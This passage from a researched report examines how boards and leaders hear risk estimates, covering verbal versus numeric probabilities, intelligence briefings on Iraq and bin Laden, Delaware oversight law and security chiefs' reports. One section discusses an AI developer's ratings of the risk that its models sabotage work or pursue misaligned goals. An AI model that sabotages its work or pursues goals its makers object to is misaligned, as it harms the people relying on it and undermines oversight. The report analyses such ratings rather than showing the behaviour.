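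Neither experiment tested directors. In both, people who were better with numbers interpreted the terms more accurately, so a board of former finance chiefs might do better than these samples. But the board would still depend on whether its briefers chose to write words or numbers. Mandel and Irwin cite several earlier studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers, and research suggesting that even accountants prefer words. One possible motive is that a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong. A risk officer who wrote "possible" last year can defend the word whatever happened, and the board can't use it to calculate a Brier score.

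### Advice hidden in the wording

People also take a verbal probability as advice. If a manager calls a data leak "unlikely", directors hear a suggestion to go ahead. If the manager says there is a 20% chance of a leak, they may start asking about it. Wintle and colleagues describe a medical experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its success was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability.

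In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) studied how stating a probability in words or in numbers affects trust in the adviser. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, a financial adviser forecast whether a share would rise substantially. Some people read that a rise was "unlikely", and others that it had "about a 20% chance" (25% in the second experiment). Other groups read "likely" or an equivalent number. Everyone then imagined acting on the forecast, learned what the share did, and rated how accurate and trustworthy the adviser was and how much blame or credit the adviser deserved.

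Giving a number protected the adviser's credibility in only one case, when the share rose despite a low stated probability. When the share did not rise, the adviser who had said "unlikely" earned more credibility than the one who had given a number. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Collins and Mandel argue that "unlikely" is clear advice not to buy, which earns praise if it works out and blame if it doesn't, while "a 20% chance" of a rise leaves the advice unclear. In the second experiment, people did find words clearer as advice than as statements of probability, and numbers clearer as statements of probability than as advice.

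This gives managers a reason to describe small risks in words. An event with a 20% chance does not happen four times out of five, and each time it does not, a manager who called it "unlikely" gains more trust than a colleague who gave the figure. The wording hurts the manager only when the event happens. Most serious AI risks that boards hear about have low stated probabilities, so this incentive may be common. However, the experiments tested a single share tip, not a working relationship.

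The participants also judged advisers' credibility by whether the implied advice had worked out. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for this, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome had almost no relation to credibility. A board that judges its advisers this way will reward those whose advice happened to turn out well, even if their probabilities were poor. Collins and Mandel suggest separating forecasts from recommendations, with a number for the forecast and a reasoned argument for the recommendation.

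### How numbers change decisions

Stating probabilities more clearly would not be worthwhile if it made leaders reckless. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether it does, using 407 national security officials at US military colleges and about 3,000 people recruited online. Most of the officials were American officers at or just below the rank of colonel, or the naval equivalent. The rest were foreign officers and civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. Like directors, such officials often have to make decisions based on evidence that other people gathered, although the decisions in the study were about military action.

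In the first experiment, 208 of the officials and about half of the online group read three invented scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some read the probabilities in words and others as percentages. They rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. The other 199 officials read only one version of the hostage scenario.

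Among those 199 officials, percentages lowered average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Among online participants, percentages lowered support for action by 0.45 points across all the scenarios. But among the 208 officials who read all three scenarios, support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The only clear effect in this group was a fall of 0.92 points for the same version of the hostage rescue that the 199 had read. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious about acting therefore comes from a single story.

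The details of that story suggest a reason. There was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the compound and, if they were, an 80% chance of getting them out alive. Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance of success, and the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages if the raid failed. Someone who reads "likely" and "very likely" can't multiply them and may imagine much better odds. Researchers' attack models for AI risk also assign a probability to each step, so a board that receives those probabilities in words would face the same difficulty. Friedman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they say the caution could also be a bias against basing decisions on numbers.

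In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves. The 208 officials and the rest of the online group answered 35 questions, 30 about facts, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and five about the future. Half the participants answered in percentages, and the others chose from seven phrases. To compare the two groups fairly, Friedman and colleagues converted the phrases to numbers and rounded the percentages to the same seven levels.

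The officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. Other ways of converting the phrases to numbers gave gaps of 6% to 11%. Those who used percentages did worse because they were overconfident. Their answers were 26 points from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for answers in phrases. Someone who is fairly sure may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, but when answering in words might choose "very likely", which covers much lower probabilities.

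The worst estimators accounted for most of the loss of accuracy. Friedman and colleagues found no significant difference between percentages and phrases among people who scored better than the median. Participants received no training or feedback during the experiment, and both might reduce the problem. A company could therefore give its directors numbers but leave the estimating to people who have practised it. If a chair asks untrained directors for percentages, the answers will show how far the directors disagree, but many will probably be too extreme.

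### Precision that nobody has

The usual argument against numbers is that they make a guess look like a measurement. A 2007 US intelligence estimate avoided them for this reason, stating that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The argument is especially strong for AI catastrophes, which have no track record.

Friedman and colleagues reasoned that if numbers create an illusion of rigour, they should make people more willing to act, strengthen their existing leanings, or make them less interested in further information. The first experiment supported none of these predictions, and numbers made people more willing to gather information. But every reader of the hostage scenario, whether given words or numbers, also saw a sentence stressing that the estimates were subjective and that the analysts had incomplete information. The experiment therefore shows that numbers do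 little harm when accompanied by such a warning. It did not test the effect of a bare "5%" on a slide after two managers have shortened the paper.

Words don't seem to convey an analyst's doubt about an estimate any better than numbers do. Mandel and Irwin asked each reader for the lowest and highest probability the analyst might have had in mind. The gap between the two averaged 32 points, and it was about the same whether people had read words, numbers or both. Words led more people to misjudge the estimate, but did not make them see it as less certain.

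A range expresses doubt more directly than a single number. Mandel and Irwin's numerical forecasts were ranges, so their results show that readers can follow them. In the experiments that Collins and Mandel set out to replicate, forecasters who turned out to be wrong kept as much credibility after saying "10%–30%" as after saying "20%", which suggests that the benefit of using numbers did not come from looking precise. In the Cybench pilot, a range would have shown a board the disagreement that the mean hid.

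A director who wants to approve a project can cite only the low end of a range, and an opponent can cite only the high end, so the briefer should also give a best guess. The briefer should say whether the range reflects disagreement among experts or one expert's uncertainty. Neither kind of range measures the strength of the evidence, or analytic confidence, which ODNI tells analysts not to state in the same sentence as a likelihood.

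According to Wintle and colleagues, a Canadian intelligence unit printed scores out of ten beside its verbal probabilities from 2004 to 2011, so that "very unlikely" was followed by "1/10". Its analysts resisted at first because they feared the figures would look scientific, but they got used to them. Alan Barnes, who promoted the system, reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgments analysts were making, which is encouraging, although he was assessing his own idea.

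Sometimes nobody has grounds for giving even a wide range of probabilities. Kent advised calling such an event only "possible", in the hope that the reader would make contingency plans. That is honest, but it doesn't tell a board how much to spend on those plans. A board that pays $1 million a year to remove the risk of a $500 million loss is acting as if the chance were at least 0.2% a year, even if nobody has said so. Stating the figure at least lets directors challenge it.

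### "Low" and "very low" in AI risk reports

Companies that build AI also summarise danger in words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used these ratings in 2026:

| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April | Overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low", but higher than for earlier models |
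| June | Alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Very low" |
| August | Misalignment in high-stakes situations | "Low" |

Misalignment here roughly means that a model pursues something its makers would object to, rather than just making a mistake. Neither "low" nor "very low" is on the US or NATO scale, so a director can't look up a probability for either term. The April comparison is useful because it at least gives the direction of change. But "not negligible" resembles the adjectives Kent wanted to ban, because it suggests a probability without stating one.

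Accounts of AI risk sometimes drop the word "very". In the February report, Anthropic called the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible", but Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) described it as low, but not negligible. Six months later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that a broader rating had risen from "very low" to "low". Anyone who remembered the February story could have thought the risk had been "low" all along. Anthropic made a similar mistake in the opening summary of its document on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which rated the alignment risk "low" when the main text rated it "very low". A director who read only the summary could not have spotted the mistake before Anthropic corrected it on June 25.

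A rating of this kind is not a probability in any case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, gives its definition of risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The report divides misalignment into three kinds: known problems, unknown severe problems that appear in many situations, and unknown severe problems that appear only in particular ones. In simplified form, the calculation is:

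risk = sum over the three kinds of (chance it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented)

Suppose one failure has a 1% chance of occurring and would do $10 billion of harm, none of which safeguards would stop. Another has a 20% chance and would do the same harm, but safeguards would stop 95% of it. Both have an expected harm of $100 million and would get the same rating, although the second is twenty times as likely to occur. A director who knew how much expected harm counts as "low" still couldn't work out the probability without knowing the size of the harm and how much of it safeguards would stop. SiliconANGLE nevertheless described the earlier rating as a "very low" *chance* that the models would cause such harm.

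In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes that month's report as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that the change reflected its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating now depends on both how much harm Anthropic expects and how sure it is, and a reader can't separate the two.

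Greater uncertainty can justify a higher estimate of expected harm. Suppose a developer's analysis puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1%. The developer is 90% sure the analysis is right, but thinks the chance would be 5% if it were wrong. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. If new incidents cut the developer's trust in its analysis to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 1.6%, although the estimate from the analysis is still 0.1%. A director who saw those figures, and not just a change from "very low" to "low", would know that the doubt was about the analysis and could ask what would settle it.

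Outsiders can still test the argument behind a rating. In February, Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR could conclude this without thinking that the risk was high, because it was judging the quality of the argument.

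Developers could fairly say that nobody knows how to put numbers on these factors, and Mowshowitz, who accepts the definition, says he doesn't know how to add up the harm in practice. A developer that rates a risk "low" has the same problem, but the word makes it harder to see. A director whose company depends on the rating can ask the developer for a rough range for each of the three factors, both now and at the time of the previous rating. If the developer can't give even a wide range, the director should treat "low" as the developer's opinion and not as an estimate to use in the company's own risk calculations.

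## How intelligence briefings report confidence and disagreement

Anthropic's "low" rating combined how much harm the company expected with how sure it was. Intelligence agencies try to report the two separately, giving a probability for the event and a level of analytic confidence, which is how well supported that probability is. They also often have to tell a leader that the experts disagree, and have sometimes done it badly.

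### Two estimates of 30%

Suppose a company is considering two AI agents. Each would earn $2 million this year, and each has a 30% chance of a failure that would cost $10 million. The first agent's 30% comes from the records of 1,000 similar companies, about 300 of which had such a failure. The second agent would pay invoices, and nobody has used one like it. One adviser thinks the company's filter will catch forged invoices and puts the chance of failure at 10%. Another thinks it won't and puts the chance at 50%. The risk officer finds them equally convincing and reports the average, 30%.

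If the board had to decide today, it should refuse both agents, because each has an expected loss of $3 million. But a conclusive test of the filter would change the second estimate from 30% to either 10% or 50%. At 10%, the expected loss would fall to $1 million, and the agent would be worth $1 million to the company. There is an even chance of that result, so the test is worth up to $500,000. More study would hardly change the first estimate, so the board can refuse that agent now. Directors who were told only that both estimates were 30% would not know that the second decision was worth postponing.

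Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that "confidence" covers three things a leader needs to know separately. The reliability of the evidence is how far the estimate rests on facts about this case rather than on what the analyst already believed. The range of reasonable opinion is how much informed people could differ. Responsiveness is how far the estimate might move if analysts had more time and money. US agencies combine all three, along with factors such as the number of sources, into a rating of "low", "moderate" or "high". A leader who hears "low confidence" can't tell whether the evidence is thin, the analysts disagree, or more work might soon change the estimate.

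A judgment can also have high probability but low confidence. In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but the CIA had found no other part of one, so he reported the judgment with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat. The low confidence made such a strike hard to justify, and he decided not to attack. Waiting also carried little risk, because analysts thought the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb.

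Analysts seem able to make these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 people online to make political forecasts and rate each one on all three aspects of confidence. People gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. The differences varied with the subject of the question, so they were not just random.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were for rockets. An Army intelligence centre that specialised in conventional weapons called the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA's analysts more confident in their view. President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to explain the agencies' mistakes. According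 to its *Case Study* of Iraq, the Army centre's two main rocket analysts hadn't known the dimensions of Iraq's own 81-millimetre rocket, which the tubes matched exactly.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (October 2002) set out the agencies' joint view. According to its key judgments, "most agencies" saw the tubes, together with other purchases, as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its uranium enrichment programme. The Energy Department's view of the tubes gets half a sentence in brackets. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted both the claim about the tubes and the wider nuclear claim. Its reasons appear at the end, although a note in the first paragraph points to them.

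Counting agencies would have misled a reader. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agencies for intercepted signals and satellite imagery were on one side, and only Energy and State were on the other, but that minority included the government's nuclear specialists. The Energy Department also agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which made its objection look minor even though it rejected the main piece of evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, one of the department's analysts later told the commission that the department had supported the nuclear judgment because it was reluctant to oppose it.

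The confidence labels didn't help. The agencies had moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but high confidence in a broader statement that it was continuing "its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs". Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "high confidence" could have meant either that the claim was about 90% likely or that most analysts agreed it was more likely than not. Hardly anyone discussed which meaning was right.

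The agencies produced the classified estimate of Iraq's weapons in three weeks. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute, found that it contained more serious dissents than any other estimate the government had declassified. Much of this doubt was missing from the public version, which, according to the institute, left out the dissents on the nuclear programme and changed "We judge Iraq has" to "Iraq has" in a statement about biological agents.

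*What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that Bush received a one-page summary that included the Energy and State departments' dissenting view of the tubes. But the WMD Commission criticised the short articles he received each morning for leaving little room for doubt in the text and none in the headlines. Frequent reports on one subject also looked like fresh confirmation, even when they all came from the same source.

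After the invasion, investigators concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets and that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme since 1991. The agencies could have learned more beforehand. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The CIA refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. "We could be much surer once we see the Italian design" would have been more useful to a president than "moderate confidence", because he would have known what to ask for.

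### The odds on bin Laden

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) collects, from published accounts, officials' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there. The head of the CIA team hunting him said 95%. Most advisers said about 80%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. The lowest estimate, 30% or 40%, came from a "red team", a group assigned to find weaknesses in the case.

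Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about even. He still ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* replayed an interview from a week after the raid in which Obama called it "a 55-45 situation".

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama gave the low figures too much weight. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, and the red team's estimate deserved less weight than the others because the team had been told to be sceptical. They note that people often default to 50% when a question looks complicated. They think the advisers should have judged one another's credibility, given the president a single figure, and said how much it might still change. By April, the CIA had tried almost every way of learning more, and each week of delay gave bin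 Laden another chance to notice the surveillance.

Obama's answer is easier to defend than this suggests, because advisers tend to be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials. Fewer than 60% of the statements they considered 90% likely to be true turned out to be true. Those were quick answers to a survey, and analysts who had studied one compound for months may have been better calibrated. Still, a president who discounts one estimate of 95% and several of 80% could reasonably end up below 69%.

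The advisers' reasons probably helped Obama more than their numbers did. When he asked why the estimates differed so much, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods because of recent successes. Morell was wary of circumstantial evidence because he had seen it mislead the CIA about Iraq. They all had the same intelligence but disagreed about how far to trust circumstantial evidence. A president can have a view on that without expertise in surveillance.

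### Four ways to present a split

An agency or a risk officer can present the same disagreement in several ways:

| Presentation | How the bin Laden estimate might have read | What the leader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled figure | "About 69%" | That anyone disagreed |
| A range | "Between 40% and 95%" | Who holds which view, and why |
| Named camps with reasons | "The team hunting him says 95% because its methods have been working. Morell says 60% because similar evidence was wrong on Iraq." | How much weight each camp deserves |
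| A majority view with a formal dissent | "Most advisers judge that he is there. One group disagrees." | That the minority may know more |

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range adds nothing to a single figure when the leader must act now. Suppose you win a prize if you draw a red marble from one of two urns that look the same. One urn is 40% red and the other is 80% red. Your chance of winning is 60%, the same as with a single urn that is 60% red. If you act as though it were 50%, you are assuming without any reason that you probably picked the worse urn. If you think you are twice as likely to have picked the better urn, your chance is 67%. By this logic every range implies a single figure, so the briefer might as well state it.

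Averaging goes wrong when the experts have seen different evidence, as Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge. In one of their examples, two analysts start by giving a war a 5% chance. One learns of secret arms purchases and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either, about 84% if the two clues are independent. So before pooling the estimates of a security chief and an outside tester, a risk officer should make sure each has seen what the other found.

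By 2014, Friedman favoured giving a single estimate together with the range of personal estimates. He told NPR that Obama's advisers could have said 65%, added that personal estimates ran from 40% to 95%, and explained that more work was unlikely to change them. The interviewer objected that any president would then ask who had given the low figure. Friedman agreed that the president should ask, but said that the advisers had already explained their differences and Obama still had to decide what to do about those differences.

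### Conflicting experts and vague experts

Experts can share the same uncertainty, all saying "between 10% and 50%", or they can conflict, with one saying 10% and another 50%. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) tested whether US insurers treat the two cases differently. The insurers set premiums for fires, floods and hurricanes using estimates from two risk-modelling firms, which either agreed on one probability, agreed on a range, or gave different precise figures.

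Insurers charged more when the firms gave vague or conflicting estimates than when they agreed on one figure, but prices did not clearly differ between vagueness and conflict. In other experiments, mostly with people who don't price risk for a living, participants preferred vague experts to conflicting ones and made more pessimistic estimates when the experts conflicted. Directors could resemble either group. If they react like the participants in those other experiments, a briefer who presents two camps instead of one range could make a board more worried without giving it new evidence.

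*Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012) reports that when experts disagree, people give extra weight to those who express certainty. The most overconfident adviser may therefore sway a board the most.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's 2017 paper includes a test of 223 officials at the US National War College who advise on or make such decisions. The officials read three invented cases: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel. Each case gave a probability and a line on each aspect of confidence, such as whether the analysts had "minimal" or "significant" disagreement. The officials then rated, out of seven, whether leaders should gather more information before choosing.

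When more study could change the estimate, the officials wanted to wait whether the analysts disagreed (5.32) or not (5.19). When more study was unlikely to change it, disagreement raised the desire to wait from 4.31 to 5.01. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible way to reason. It could also be wasteful, because those officials wanted more information after reading that it probably wouldn't help. A board that hears "the experts are split" on an AI product might also respond by commissioning another review, so the briefer should say whether a review could settle the question.

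### Where experts on AI risk part ways

A briefer needs to know why experts disagree about AI before explaining it to a board. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026, first posted December 2025) looked for the reasons in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, fill in unspoken ones, and sort them all into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

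| Type of root disagreement | AI as a threat to humanity's existence | AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40% | 38% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% |
| Values | 11% | 7% |

On the threat to humanity, facts made up 39% of premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. The two camps mostly accept the same facts but expect different things to follow from them. Koçak and colleagues describe the split as one between design and emergence. Optimists think of AI as something people design, so its makers can foresee and control what it does, and it need not have the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists expect unforeseen abilities and failures to emerge, and think technology will outrun human oversight.

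One example of expert disagreement pairs Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of an AI far more capable than people. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a disaster caused by a bad one. Directors can understand both questions, and a smaller version of the second applies to any company: if an AI agent does something wrong, can we undo it?

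Values and definitions played a larger role in the arguments about AI companions. Guests often disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, which no measurement of loneliness would settle. But there were few arguments on this subject, so this difference could be due to chance.

The percentages are best treated as rough. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the episodes run from 2018 to 2026, so some apparent disagreements about forecasts may only reflect what people knew at the time. The two guests in the pair on jobs, for example, spoke more than 300 episodes apart. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments the models extracted and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover whether the models had classified the disagreements correctly. Guests also leave many of their values unspoken, so the models may have missed some conflicts over values. Koçak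 and colleagues reply that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causes. Those experts hardly converged, so identifying the disputed premise may help a board more than it helps the experts.

### Whether to show leaders the disputed premise

Leaders who have access to dissenting views can still choose the view that suits them, as senior officials did in the dispute over the tubes. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that publicised the dispute, found that officials at first spoke as if nobody disagreed with them, then tried to discredit the dissenters once the dispute was public. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* also reports that officials played down the Energy and State departments' objections.

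Pooling the estimates doesn't remove the temptation to favour the convenient expert, because somebody has to choose the weights, and in a company that may be the manager who wants the project approved. The board then sees one figure and can't tell whether the manager gave in to that temptation. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest giving the job to a "synthesizer" who judges the estimates without producing one, which helps only if that person has no stake in the answer. The Iraq case also shows the value of letting more people see the dissent, since officials could speak as if everyone agreed only while the public didn't know about it. If every director has read about a disagreement, a chair who picks the convenient side has to do so in front of colleagues who know about the other.

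Stating the premise behind an estimate is most useful when someone can test that premise. If the risk officer in the opening example reports "30%, or 10% if the filter catches forged invoices and 50% if it doesn't", a director who wants the agent can still choose 10%, but is then claiming that the filter works, and a colleague can ask for a test of that claim.

No company can test whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace. A director can hold either view for years without being proved wrong, so a briefing that presents two opposing camps leaves directors freer to pick the one they prefer, with less to check it against. On such a question, the briefer should start with a pooled estimate from experts outside the company, then give the range of estimates and the assumption behind it. A director who prefers one end of the range then has to explain why the experts at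 the other end deserve no weight.

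## How technical risk reaches a corporate board

A US president can hear from several agencies that do not answer to one another, which is how the Energy Department came to dissent on the aluminium tubes. Directors seldom have rival sources like these. The people who understand a technical risk mostly work for the chief executive, and managers write the papers that the board uses to oversee them. *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), by the lawyers Bafus, Bell and Grasso, says that directors depend "almost entirely on management" for the information they use to judge a company. Outside auditors check the accounts every year, but few companies have anyone who routinely checks what managers tell the board about technical risks.

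US company law is meant to make up for this. Most of the largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect directors to make sure that news of serious risks can reach the board. Delaware law also lets directors rely on the people who report those risks.

### The duty to set up a reporting system

The duty takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors can breach it by setting up no system for reporting risks to the board, or by having one and knowingly failing to monitor it, for instance by ignoring clear signs of trouble. Either way, the person suing must show bad faith, so directors who honestly tried and failed are not liable. Delaware judges have called this possibly the hardest claim to win in company law.

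For years stockholders almost always lost such cases. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries infected eight adults in Kansas and Texas with listeria, and three of them died. A stockholder sued the directors on the company's behalf. The lower court dismissed the case because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, paid an outside laboratory to test for contamination, and had managers who regularly briefed the board on operations.

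In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. The manual and the tests showed that managers were following food-safety rules, at least nominally, but not that the board had a way to find out whether the ice cream was safe. According to the complaint, which drew on the company's records, no board committee dealt with food safety, the board had no schedule for discussing it, and no rule required managers to report on it. The judges also rejected the argument that briefings on operations were enough, because managers mention operations at almost any board meeting and no board could ever breach the duty under that standard.

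Blue Bell's managers gave the directors some favourable information about food safety but withheld important reports that were much less favourable. Inspectors later found that positive listeria tests at the Oklahoma plant had been growing more frequent for over three years. Even a director who read every board paper closely would have been falsely reassured. In March 2015, two days after a recall, the board passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and staff. Less than a month later, the company recalled all its products.

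The ruling let the case go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true. The judges said they were considering only whether the board had tried to create a reporting system and were "not examining the effectiveness" of one after the fact.

### What Boeing's directors heard

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor received a false reading and pushed the nose down. Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) draws on the stockholders' complaint and the company's records to set out what the directors knew and when.

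Before the first crash, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Its audit committee handled risk but focused on financial risk. Managers told directors about production, costs and competition. They mentioned safety when they chose to, usually while discussing something else. Employees who worried about safety had no channel to the board. Managers had seen warning signs about the aircraft, but the directors had not heard about them.

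After the first crash, Boeing's chief executive took about a week to write to the board. When the press reported that the company had withheld information about the software, he told directors that the reports were wrong and the aircraft was safe. The directors first discussed the crash more than three weeks after it happened, on an optional telephone call. In February 2019 they decided to postpone their own investigation. By then they had conflicting accounts from the press and the chief executive, but they did not ask anyone independent which was right.

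The judge let the stockholders pursue both kinds of claim: that the board had no system for hearing about safety before the first crash, and that it ignored a red flag afterwards. The parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary.

The failures before and after the crash need different remedies. Regular safety reports might have alerted the board to the software's weakness before anyone died. After the crash, the board already had the warning but needed a reason to doubt the chief executive.

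### The right to rely on others

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law says that directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, including its chief executive, or from its employees or board committees (quoted by the law firm Skadden, 2014). The same protection covers reliance on outsiders if the director reasonably believes that the subject falls within the outsider's professional competence and the company chose the outsider with reasonable care.

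The statute therefore sets more conditions on an outsider's advice than on a report from the manager whose project the board is discussing. Directors must rely on either in good faith, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) describes as the most important and trickiest requirement. A director who knows that a report is wrong can't use it as a defense. But the statute doesn't require directors to ask how often the manager's earlier estimates were accurate, or whether the manager would benefit from the board's approval.

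Few people would serve on boards without a rule protecting directors who rely on reports in good faith, since nobody can check everything in a large company. But the rule also protects much of what this account calls deference. If a manager reports that "vendor rates risk low" and a director believes it in good faith, a court would probably not hold the director liable, even if the vendor's appendix contained good evidence of danger. The law therefore gives directors little reason to resist the psychological tendency to trust experts.

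The right to rely on reports doesn't help a board that received none. Blue Bell's directors, for example, could hardly claim to have relied on food-safety warnings they never received. Together, the two rules push boards to obtain reports and then allow them to rely on them.

### What security chiefs tell boards

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for AI, because boards have spent years receiving reports on it from specialists whose work most directors can't check. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, public companies must describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cyber risk, name any committee responsible, and explain how the board or committee is informed of that risk. They must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The SEC also proposed requiring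 companies to disclose which directors had cyber expertise, but left this out of the final rule.

In a survey by the advisory firm IANS and two partners, 95% of chief information security officers (CISOs) said they updated their boards regularly, according to Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026). But many boards mostly listened, and the sessions tended to focus on compliance. SecurityInfoWatch's *The New Boardroom Imperative* reports that most discussions lasted only about 30 minutes.

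Directors in the survey were much more satisfied with reporting on regulation than with reporting on evolving threats. According to SecurityBrief US, 82% rated reporting on regulation satisfactory or excellent. According to IANS's *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade* (2026), 53% wanted better reporting on the impact of evolving threats, 47% on AI and other new technology, and 41% on what cyber risk means for the business. Only 6% called the reporting on evolving threats excellent.

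So directors are content with facts about the present but unhappy with judgments about the future, which need probabilities. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, and a director who can't check a report may rate a clear but wrong one as excellent. The 82% may also be partly because most directors already know about regulation. IANS also sells advice to security chiefs, who are the obvious customers for help improving their reports.

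Security chiefs seem to put enough effort into board reports. eSecurity Planet's *Improving CISO to Board Cyber Risk Reporting* (2026) describes a small study, based on 42 survey responses and more than 20 interviews, in which most of them spent over ten hours on each report. More than half of the organisations had never formally defined how much cyber risk they would accept. If a director in one of those organisations hears that a breach has a 5% chance of happening, there is no agreed limit to compare that figure with.

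Security Boulevard's *Qualitative Study on Boards' Cybersecurity Risk Decision Making* (2025) gives one reason why directors may listen for half an hour without discussing what they hear. Researchers interviewed 18 senior people connected with some of Britain's largest companies and found that directors often avoid asking the right questions because they fear looking like novices. The board then depends on whoever is presenting and reduces the subject to a budget decision. A security chief who asks for £3 million and gets it without a question may take the board's silence for understanding.

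Only four of the 18 were non-executive directors, the part-time outsiders who are supposed to do the questioning. Five were security chiefs and the rest were executives and consultants, which means much of this evidence is other people's impressions of what directors fear. Still, it is consistent with the survey, and few directors would volunteer such a fear to a pollster.

### Whether an expert director helps

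A company could appoint a director who isn't afraid to ask questions. Fewer than 15% of 1,000 randomly chosen US public companies disclosed having a director with cybersecurity experience, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (2025). The post summarises *Inexpert Supervision*, a study of how boards oversee cyber risk, based on 38 long interviews.

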